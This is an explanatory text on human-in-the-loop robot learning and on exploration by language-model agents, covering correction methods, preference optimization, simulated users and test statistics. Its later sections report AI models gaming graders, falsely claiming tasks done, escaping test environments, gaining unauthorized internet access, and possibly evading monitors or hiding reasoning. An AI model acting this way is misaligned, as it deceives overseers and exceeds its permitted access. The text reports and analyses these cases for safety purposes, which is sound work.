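Some corrections can do harm by teaching the robot too quickly. In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked at how corrections affect a policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. A policy that chooses equally between two routes has an entropy of 1 bit. If a few corrections reduce its chance of trying one of the routes to 1%, its entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

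E2HiL estimates how much each recorded step would change the policy's entropy. It leaves the 10% of steps with the largest effect out of its policy updates because they could make the robot stop exploring too early. It also leaves out the 5% with the smallest effect because the robot learns almost nothing from them. Most of the steps E2HiL left out came from people.

In one test, the robot had to touch a cube that could be in either of two places. With E2HiL, it learned to reach the first place after about 10,000 steps, kept exploring, and mastered the second by 33,000. With ordinary HIL-SERL, it learned more slowly and needed more human help.

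On six tasks with another robot arm, E2HiL raised HIL-SERL's average success rate from 66.7% to 84.2%. Leaving out the same share of steps at random did not bring a comparable improvement on the one task where Deng, Lin and colleagues tried it, which is good evidence that it matters which steps are left out. But the intervention rate fell only from 59.4% to 50.0%, so people still controlled the robot half the time.

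*ReF-HIL* uses successful human experience to estimate how valuable a reasonable action should be in each state, and it penalizes the online critic only for estimates below this reference. The critic can therefore learn early that a long sequence of actions leads to success, and can still give a higher value to better actions. A second part, the "Human Action Fence", keeps the policy close to actions people have taken. Within the fence, the robot can choose the action with the highest value, with no penalty for differing from the person.

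The freedom to differ from the reference action inside the fence seems important. On a task in which the robot routes two cables, success after 70 minutes was 45% with a penalty for differing and 90% without it, though each figure comes from only one training run.

ReF-HIL reached 90% success on its five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, with final success rates of 91.7% to 100%. HIL-SERL reached 0% to 16.7% on the same tasks, far below its results elsewhere, so the size of the gap may depend partly on the set-up. The fence isn't always useful, since removing it on a gear-assembly task raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the length of an attempt.

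### Detecting a stall automatically

All of these methods still need a person to notice when the robot is stuck. Deng, Gao and colleagues developed UniIntervene, a system that monitors the robot for stalls and tries to get it moving again.

It first learns to estimate progress from recorded attempts. In a successful attempt, the estimate should rise evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed one it should stay at 0. During training, UniIntervene predicts what the robot's current action will lead to and estimates the progress, $V_t$, from that prediction. It then learns to predict a risk score

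$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i\,\big(\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in estimated progress from one step to the next, $\epsilon$ is the progress expected per step, and $K$ is the number of recent steps it looks at. The factor $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02, $K$ is 10, and all ten steps count equally. A robot that has been stuck at 0.3 for ten steps gets a score of $0.7 \times 10 \times 0.02 = 0.14$. A robot also at 0.3 that made normal progress on nine steps and slipped back by 0.02 on the other gets about 0.03. One slip is much less likely to trigger a takeover than a long stall. This is sensible because a robot often has to give up a little progress to get a better grip.

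The factor $1 - V_t$ makes UniIntervene less likely to interrupt a robot that is nearly finished. A robot stuck at $V_t = 0.9$ for ten steps would score only 0.02. This could delay help for a plug caught just short of the socket if the progress estimate is already high there.

After detecting a stall, UniIntervene has to choose where the robot should go next. It stores earlier states in which somebody had to intervene, each paired with a state of high estimated value that the robot reached later in the same attempt. It finds the stored intervention state most similar to the current one and uses the paired state as a target. A recovery policy, trained by imitation on the movements between such pairs, then steers the robot towards the target. In one memory-card episode, the takeover began at step 13, and the robot finished at step 42 without further help.

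Deng, Gao and colleagues tested UniIntervene on five real tasks, including inserting a tube and folding a towel. Average success was 88%, compared with 81% for ordinary HIL-SERL, while the intervention rate fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The difference in success is seven episodes out of 100, which could be chance. The fall in the intervention rate is more convincing, because it occurred on all five tasks and the figures cover three training runs.

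Intervening at the right time isn't enough if the robot recovers to the wrong place. Removing the remembered recovery targets from UniIntervene lowered average success on two tasks from 95% to 85%, even though the system remained just as accurate at deciding when to intervene. The memory also limits the system, since it may have no suitable target for a new kind of failure.

### Learning when to stop helping

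UniIntervene learns its recovery behaviour before task training starts, and that behaviour stays fixed while the robot improves. A takeover that rescues the robot early in training may only interrupt it once it is competent. The robot can also come to rely on help, because it gets little practice at the parts of the task that its helper always does.

UniIntervene++ therefore learns during training whether to help. At each decision point, a program called the scheduler chooses one of three controllers:

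- The robot's current policy acts without help.
- Trajectory correction steers the gripper towards a point on a successful demonstration.
- CodePolicy plans a sequence of movements and gripper actions from the estimated positions of the objects.

The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time. Suppose help leads to success nine times in ten and carries a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring time, the scheduler should stop using help once the robot's own policy succeeds more than eight times in ten.

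But if the scheduler always picks the helper, it gets no data showing that the policy has improved. UniIntervene++ sets aside stretches of training as tests, in which the robot has to act without automated help. The robot passes if it finishes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. The tests get longer after several passes and shorter if the robot strays too far or a safety problem occurs.

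On a ring-transfer task, the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88.33% during training, while the scheduler increased the policy's share of control from 35.78% to 90.51%. A team would want a helper to give up control like this as the policy improves. However, Lin and colleagues didn't measure how much the unaided tests contributed, since every version of the scheduler they compared included them.

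The second study covered five tasks, some of them new, and evaluated each method in 300 test episodes.

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

With UniIntervene++, people or automated controllers were still in charge of the robot for 56.04% of the steps, about the same share that people controlled with HIL-SERL. Human help fell almost entirely because automated help replaced it.

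CodePolicy was essential to that saving. Without it, success fell to zero on both tasks where this was tested, because the robot almost never reached the reward. Removing trajectory correction instead left success at 50% and 47%. A team therefore needs a program that can already do much of the task, and the intervention rate doesn't include any work needed to prepare it. Learning when to use the helpers also mattered, but less. A scheduler that picked controllers at random with fixed probabilities reached 75% and 80%, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the full system.

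### Errors when control changes hands

A takeover can make the robot overestimate the value of the states that came before it. Suppose a robot jams a plug, and the operator then frees it and finishes the insertion in 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, the later success can raise the estimated value of the jammed position to as much as $0.97^{30}$, or about 0.40. If the robot can't yet escape from that position by itself, the position's true value is close to zero.

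This may be why Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success. They found that these takeovers make the value estimates too high, particularly early on, and can make training unstable. Their operators did use long takeovers at the start, so the advice is to avoid relying on them. A short correction that puts the robot back within reach of the goal lets it try the last part itself.

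*ReF-HIL* deals with the same problem by lowering the estimated value of up to ten robot actions just before a takeover, relative to the reference action. At ten actions a second, this covers the last second. This allows for slower reactions than RLIF's penalty on a single step, but if a person waits several seconds before helping, the original mistake may still go uncorrected. Operators can also mark states from which the robot can't recover, and ReF-HIL then trains the critic to treat these as leading to failure.

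A takeover can also make the robot's arm jump if the person's controls are in a different position from the arm. In the Q-OIL experiments, the operator controls the two-armed robot through a second pair of arms. These copy the robot's movements while it works alone, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes hold of them.

Giving control back too early can waste the correction. In one attempt at the ring task, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot carried nothing to the target. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper, lined it up again and grasped the ring before moving on. A helper therefore has to check that the robot is in the right place and has what it needs for the next step.

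### Unproductive exploration and unsafe exploration

UniIntervene's risk score measures unproductive exploration, such as a robot wobbling beside a socket for a minute, which may not endanger anyone. It doesn't measure danger to people. If a robot swings a glass past somebody's face while bringing it closer to its destination at the expected speed, $\epsilon - \Delta V$ is zero at every step, and so is the score.

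| What the robot is doing | Stall detector | Safety critic trained on this danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wobbling harmlessly beside the socket | Steps in | Does nothing |
| Moving quickly towards the goal, past a person's hand | Does nothing | Steps in |
| Pressing ever harder on a jammed plug | Steps in once the stall has lasted long enough | Steps in when the force becomes dangerous |

The two kinds of monitor can also conflict. A safety critic might stop the robot to let a person pass, and a stall detector might then classify the pause as a lack of progress and try to get the robot moving again. If a team uses both, the safety critic should override the stall detector.

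Fewer takeovers therefore don't show that there were fewer hazards. Suppose a person controls 5,403 of 10,000 steps with HIL-SERL and 77 with UniIntervene++, which matches the average rates in the second study. If 20 of the HIL-SERL steps and all 77 of the UniIntervene++ steps were responses to danger, human control would have fallen by almost 99% while the time spent responding to danger nearly quadrupled. The published rates don't separate responses to danger from other takeovers, so they can't rule this out. The time spent responding to danger could also have fallen, since a robot that flails less has fewer chances to hit something.

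UniIntervene++ still needs a person as a backup for safety. The remaining takeovers came mostly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The earlier UniIntervene paper likewise says people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

Automated help can make that supervision harder, because an operator who has almost nothing to do may not be paying attention when they need to take over. If a late reaction could injure someone, the team needs a safeguard that works without the operator, such as a limit on the arm's speed and force.

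## Exploration by language-model agents that deal with users and live systems

An operator can usually see within seconds that a robot arm is stuck, but judging a language-model agent takes longer because one trial may be a page of advice, a refund issued through a shop's software or several hours of programming. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of writing, then often use reinforcement learning to improve how it answers questions and does tasks. Pretraining gives the agent a great deal of knowledge before it starts to explore, and this knowledge affects what it tries and what it misses.

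### Sampling from a pretrained model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and a finished response is an episode. An agent that operates software makes tool calls, which are commands to other programs such as a search engine or a booking system, and it can be more convenient to count each call as one action.

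Choosing tokens at random would be hopeless because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token responses, almost all of them nonsense. Pretraining removes most of this problem because the model proposes plausible text from the start. If pretraining gave an agent a 90% chance of pressing the right button at each step of the 20-step lock, the agent would open it about once in eight attempts instead of once in a million.

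The drawback is that the agent hardly ever tries anything its pretraining makes unlikely. If it produces a certain answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in $k$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance per sample | 16 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

If a model gives a good answer with probability $p = 0.001$, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. A computer can generate those quickly, but a program or person also has to identify the good one. A program can check 3,000 answers to a sum, but if the task is to give advice and a person needs a minute to read each answer, checking them all takes 50 hours.

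Drawing many samples also works only while they remain drafts. An agent can write 1,000 versions of an email without harming anybody, but it can't send them all to find out which gets the best reply.

### Online preference learning and the XPO bonus

People often train language models with preference comparisons, choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. In offline training, all the responses come from the initial model. In online training, the model produces new responses as it improves, and people or other models compare those.

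Training usually also keeps the model fairly close to the initial one. Xie and colleagues write the goal as maximizing

$$E_\pi\left[r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the quality of a response $\tau$, and $\pi(\tau)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ are its probabilities under the new model and the initial one. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the initial model.

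Suppose there are two possible answers, one of which is 1 point higher in quality. The initial model gives the better answer only 0.1% of the time. The best policy for this goal still gives it only 0.7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, but 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows a large improvement, but the model first has to find the better answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $g(\tau)$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$, which is positive when the new model is more likely than the initial one to write $\tau$. For a preferred response $\tau_+$ and a rejected one $\tau_-$, DPO minimizes

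$$-\log \sigma\big(g(\tau_+) - g(\tau_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the initial model.

Online DPO repeats this with fresh responses from the current model. Xie and colleagues call it passive exploration, because nothing encourages the model to write something different. They prove that in a problem with just two possible answers, it can remain well short of the best policy for as many as

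$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds of comparison. That is 259 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$, about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$.

Their own method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), compares a response from the current model with one from the initial model. It also adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{\tau}_i)$$

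Here $\tilde{\tau}_i$ are the responses from the initial model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Because training minimizes the total, this term rewards the model for making the initial model's usual responses less likely.

In the example with two answers, the first 20 rounds will probably compare the common answer only with itself. The DPO loss for such a comparison does not depend on the probability the model gives to the rare answer, so Online DPO does nothing to raise that probability. The XPO bonus raises it, so the model soon writes the rare answer and somebody compares it with the common one. If the rare answer is worse, further comparisons will outweigh the bonus.

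Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs grows with

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could learn and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall. The coverability coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, measures how well one fixed mixture of responses could cover everything those policies might write. With two possible answers it is at most 2, however small $\beta$ is, so the exponential wait disappears.

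The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy, that no policy's probabilities differ too much from the initial model's, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Training must also find the exact minimum of the loss in each round, which probably gets harder as $\beta$ shrinks. Finally, each action must lead to a predictable next state. This holds while a model is writing, because the next state is the text with one more token, but a user's reply is unpredictable. The guarantee therefore covers single responses but not whole conversations.

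The full bound also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, so adding one point to that range multiplies the number of comparisons by at least 55. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) presents a different sampling scheme whose bound grows only polynomially with every parameter. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing family of methods that add an exploration bonus to DPO, including several that avoid the exponential term by measuring performance differently. These methods improve the theory, but nobody knows $C_{\text{cov}}$ for a large language model, so a team can't use the formulas to estimate how many labels it will need.

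### Does deliberate exploration save human labels?

In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or simpler exploration while using significantly less preference data. A preference model supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether XPO saves people time.

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). They trained a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. At one minute per comparison, people would spend about 333 hours instead of 3,333.

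For each prompt, the algorithm generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which response a person would prefer. The algorithm selects for feedback the pair on which their predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

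Exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The offline baseline never collected comparisons of its improved responses, while the new algorithm updated the model after every 64 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to every training signal, because online training otherwise eventually made the model worse. They say earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold savings on narrower sets of prompts.

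A program also stood in for the people. It used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It made choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning algorithm assumes but real people don't follow exactly. The same program evaluated the finished models, so some of the measured improvement could come from learning what this program rates highly.

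Asghari and colleagues also project that, at a million labels, their algorithm will need only a thousandth as many labels as offline training. To get that figure, they extended the curve for offline training to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they tested, so it is much less well supported than the tenfold result.

This method also doesn't solve the problem of rare answers, as XPO tries to. It picks the most useful pair from 16 samples, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from about 98% of such sets of samples. The sampling considers only the five most probable tokens at each step, so it can't produce an answer that needs any other token until training moves that token into the top five.

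*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports faster learning when only a few queries are available, but it too used a substitute for human annotators and mainly measured the reward model's accuracy. Deliberate exploration therefore reduces the number of simulated labels needed, sometimes greatly. It probably reduces the number of human labels needed too, since choosing informative pairs should help with any reasonably consistent annotator, but these experiments don't show by how much.

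### Replacing users and judges with programs

A person can compare two finished responses faster than they can hold a conversation. Suppose a customer-service agent needs 100,000 practice conversations of six minutes each. Real customers would spend 10,000 hours on them, and the agent could learn only as fast as customers turned up. If it gave harmful advice in one conversation out of 20, it would mislead 5,000 people.

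Developers therefore often use a simulated user, usually another language model given instructions such as "you want to return a pair of shoes but have lost the receipt". The agent's tool calls can go to a copy of the shop's database, where a mistaken refund costs nothing. Many of these conversations can run at once.

An AI judge replaces the person who evaluates the result. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model compares responses according to written principles. It cites a 2023 comparison that found similar alignment quality with AI and human labels. Its own method computes the reward from the probabilities a model gives to each token, rather than from a model's judgement.

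People still have to write the principles and check that the judge applies them sensibly. That takes far less time than labelling every response, but an error in the judge affects every label it gives, not just the share that one careless person would have labelled.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real users. Both worked with agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a user through conversation and tool use. The simulators made the tasks easier and raised the agents' success rates. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

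The study also found that the benchmark's automatic, rule-based score was unrelated to how good people thought the help was. Using such a score as the reward therefore isn't enough to correct for an overly kind simulator, because the agent might complete the task in a way that real users find unpleasant or confusing.

Uniformly positive feedback is too flattering, and it is also less useful for learning. Suppose real users approve of 90% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones, while a simulator approves of 98% and 94%. By the usual statistical standards, telling good conversations from bad would take about seven of each with real users and about 370 of each with the simulator. The simulator may still be cheaper, but the extra conversations offset part of its advantage.

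*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of agents. The simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than people doing the same task. An agent that has practised only with simulated users may respond poorly to a customer who sends a short, angry message and leaves. The study also examines whether simulation represents some groups of users better than others, which matters because an average success rate can hide poor service to one group.

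Until recently there was little evidence on this. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that researchers often used simulators in place of real users but seldom compared the two directly. The comparison with 451 users is large enough to take seriously, but it covers only one benchmark, and simulators will probably improve.

### Learning a simulator's quirks

A difference of this kind can change how an agent behaves when it trains on a simulator. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied when the customer-service agent checks that a refund has gone through before ending the conversation. If it skips the check and says everything is settled, only 20% of real customers are satisfied, but a polite simulated customer thanks it 95% of the time.

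Reinforcement learning will favour the announcement because it raises the success rate in training from 80% to 95%, even though the rate with real customers would fall to 20%. More exploration makes this worse because it helps the agent find the loophole. The agent in the apple arena similarly learned to trigger its bonus without eating the apple.

The studies of simulated users concern testing, so they don't show how often training produces such behaviour. The evidence is better for agents that learn the quirks of an automatic grader. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a training run from February 2026. The model, Mythos Preview, began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks whose instructions mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to get a reward meant for honesty.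 Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks before continuing.

In April, Anthropic stopped making changes to its training environments for about a month while it overhauled them. Each environment consists of a task and the software and grading rules around it. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating.

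To test what such faults can lead to, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model would take harmful actions to get a high score, even in tasks very different from those on which it had learned to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. This is strong evidence that faulty rewards can have wide effects, though Anthropic concentrated the faults on purpose, and another language model simulated the results of the tool calls in these tests.

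Strouse and colleagues made their cooking agent more adaptable by training it with varied partners, and a team could vary its simulated users in the same way. The team would still need some conversations with real people, because simulators built on similar language models may all be polite in the same way.

### Incidents in evaluation and in training

Giving an agent a copy of a shop's database prevents real refunds only as long as the agent can't reach the real database. In 2026, several agents escaped the environments that were supposed to contain them.

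Most of the known incidents happened during evaluation, when developers test a model without changing it. In July, OpenAI agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

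On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account.

If an unauthorized action helps a model get a reward during training, the next update makes similar actions more likely. An evaluation doesn't update the model, so developers can repair the test afterward and still have the same model.

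OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case outside training and evaluation, in which the company paused employees' access to a model for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

### What the pauses cost

The incidents in evaluation also delayed training, because similar models train in similar environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally capable at cyberattacks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller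 experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reports.

| Measure | Time | What led to it |
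|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of a training run | 3 days of training | Behaviour in training |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its environments | About a month | Faults in training environments |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks | An incident in evaluation, and Astra's expected capabilities |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Incidents in evaluation |
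| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days | An incident in training |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or almost 7% of a year. The pauses didn't stop exactly the same work, so the total is only a rough measure of the delay. Anthropic's freeze stopped only changes to the environments, not training. Some of the time also went to repairs that the companies would have needed eventually.

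InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, mentions that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of new models by six weeks. This delay is not counted here as a cost of exploration, because Anthropic said it was unrelated to safety incidents and because pretraining comes before the exploration discussed here.

Monitoring requires continuing computing and staff time. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The system checks every token for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims for it to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

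An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds could make 360 in an hour if nobody stopped it, and a training run may involve thousands of agents. OpenAI has since built a control that stops further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, but a person or an automated system still has to give the order.

Anthropic's new safeguard for evaluations works more like the Blocker in HIRL. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, but changed it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Without that change, the model could learn to get around the classifier, much as the Road Runner agent found a way to die that its Blocker didn't recognize.

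### Safety cases for training runs

A pause comes after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally these would be safety cases, thorough, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

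The guidelines cover three layers of protection, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding cheating. Developers would clean up the training tasks, penalize attempts to exploit them and track whether the model recognizes that it is in a test.
- Containment should keep the agent away from outside systems. Developers would repeatedly let models from the current run attack the barriers and then repair any gaps.
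- Monitoring should detect harmful actions as they happen and pause the run automatically if necessary. Developers would store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

The guidelines also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders. If the reward depended on that reasoning, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else, and monitors would lose an important source of evidence. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

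IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If staff didn't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. These rules give people inside the company a reason to raise problems early, but the same managers may be under pressure to release the model.

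A safety case for training must also cover behaviour that the model hasn't learned yet. Engineers can test an aircraft part before a flight and expect it to stay much the same, but a training run keeps changing the model. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an aspiration. Checking the model regularly during the run, with the authority to stop it, therefore matters as much as the safety case written beforehand.

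By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now holds that frontier models should train without live internet access. This removes many ways for exploration to do harm, but agents must then learn about websites and users from inaccurate copies and simulations. OpenAI accepts that the new requirements slow its releases.

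It also says that pausing set it back relative to competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether they applied comparable standards, as InfoCom reports. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards that would require every company to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models exceed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce these standards.

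## Measuring whether cost fell and safety held

A team has to measure the right things in enough trials to show that a safeguard works or that a method saves people time. Studies of robots that learn with human help usually report a success rate and an intervention rate, but neither measures how long people worked or what the robot damaged.

### What to record

A team needs five records for each training run:

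- Unaided success is the share of test episodes that the trained policy completes with nobody helping.
- Environment steps should include those that a person or another program controlled.
- Elapsed time should cover the whole run, including pauses.
- Total human minutes include setup, demonstrations, watching, takeovers, resets and labelling. Two people in the room for an hour count as 120 minutes.
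- The violation log has an entry for every breach of a safety rule, including those that happen while a person is in control.

Success during training is a poor measure of how well a policy works without help, because an operator may have rescued the episode. Luo and colleagues say their training curve for HG-DAgger probably looks too good for this reason. *ReF-HIL* avoids the problem by testing the final policies separately, without human help.

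Published times also differ in what they include. Luo and colleagues count scripted movements, deliberate stops and computation in their training times, while *ReF-HIL* leaves out pretraining. *Mulligan* adds up the durations of the recorded movements, and on a cable-routing task the clock time was about three times that total.

Measuring human time requires a rule for what counts as work. *RoboLineage* (2026), a study of software for managing robot training data, counts waiting time if the person can't do anything else, but not the hours a computer spends training. It also leaves out hardware repairs and first-time setup, which makes sense for routine work, but a team starting a new task should include both.

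### A ledger for two invented runs

Suppose a team trains the glass-clearing robot twice. In Run A an operator makes all the corrections. In Run B a program makes most of them, but the operator stays in case of danger. All the figures are invented.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps, at ten a second | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| Steps under human control | 25% | 5% |
| Elapsed time, training and resets | 140 min | 215 min |
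| Human time: setup | 30 min | 90 min |
| Human time: demonstrations | 20 min | 60 min |
| Human time: watching and takeovers | 120 min | 180 min |
| Human time: resets | 20 min | 35 min |
| Human time: checking success labels | 10 min | 25 min |
| Total human time | 200 min | 390 min |
| Unaided successes in 100 test episodes | 88 | 90 |
| Glasses knocked over during training | 4 | 6 |

Run B takes almost twice as much human time as Run A, even though the operator controls the robot for nine minutes in Run B and 30 minutes in Run A. A paper that counted only takeover time would therefore report a 70% saving for Run B.

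Run B could still save time on later tasks. If the program let one person watch four robots at once, watching would take 45 minutes per robot and the total would fall to 255 minutes. If the extra hour of setup were also needed only once, later tasks would take 195 minutes, slightly less than Run A. The operator in Run A couldn't look after four robots, because correcting them would take up all the available time.

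The robot knocks over one glass per 18,000 steps in both runs. It knocks over more glasses in Run B because that run lasts longer, so a team should publish both the number of violations and the number of steps.

### What 20 test episodes can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 test episodes. Its true success rate could easily be 75% or 95%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

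$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
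| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that a team needs about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70%. At one minute per trial, testing both policies takes almost 12 hours.

Many published differences are therefore weak evidence. In *DexHiL* (2026), a robot hand learned to pull out tissues. It succeeded in 19 of 20 tests (95%) with the new method and 16 of 20 (80%) with a simpler version. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time (p = .34 by Fisher's exact test).

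A small test can still reveal a large change. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After somebody reorganized the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. If the success rate were still 65%, eight failures in a row would happen less than once in 4,000 such tests.

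More test episodes can't show whether a second training run would do as well. The error margins in *ReF-HIL* come from three batches of test episodes, not from separate training runs. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) counts each complete attempt to generate and train a policy as one trial. That is the right unit for judging a training method, but each trial takes much more work. Even ten successes in ten attempts give an interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate.

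### What a clean safety record can show

Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible violation rate |
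|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

To support a claim that violations happen less than once in 100,000 trials, a team needs about 300,000 trials without a violation. At a minute each, they take 208 days of nonstop testing. A single violation raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials. A simulator can run that many, but the result applies to the real robot only if the simulator reproduces the danger correctly.

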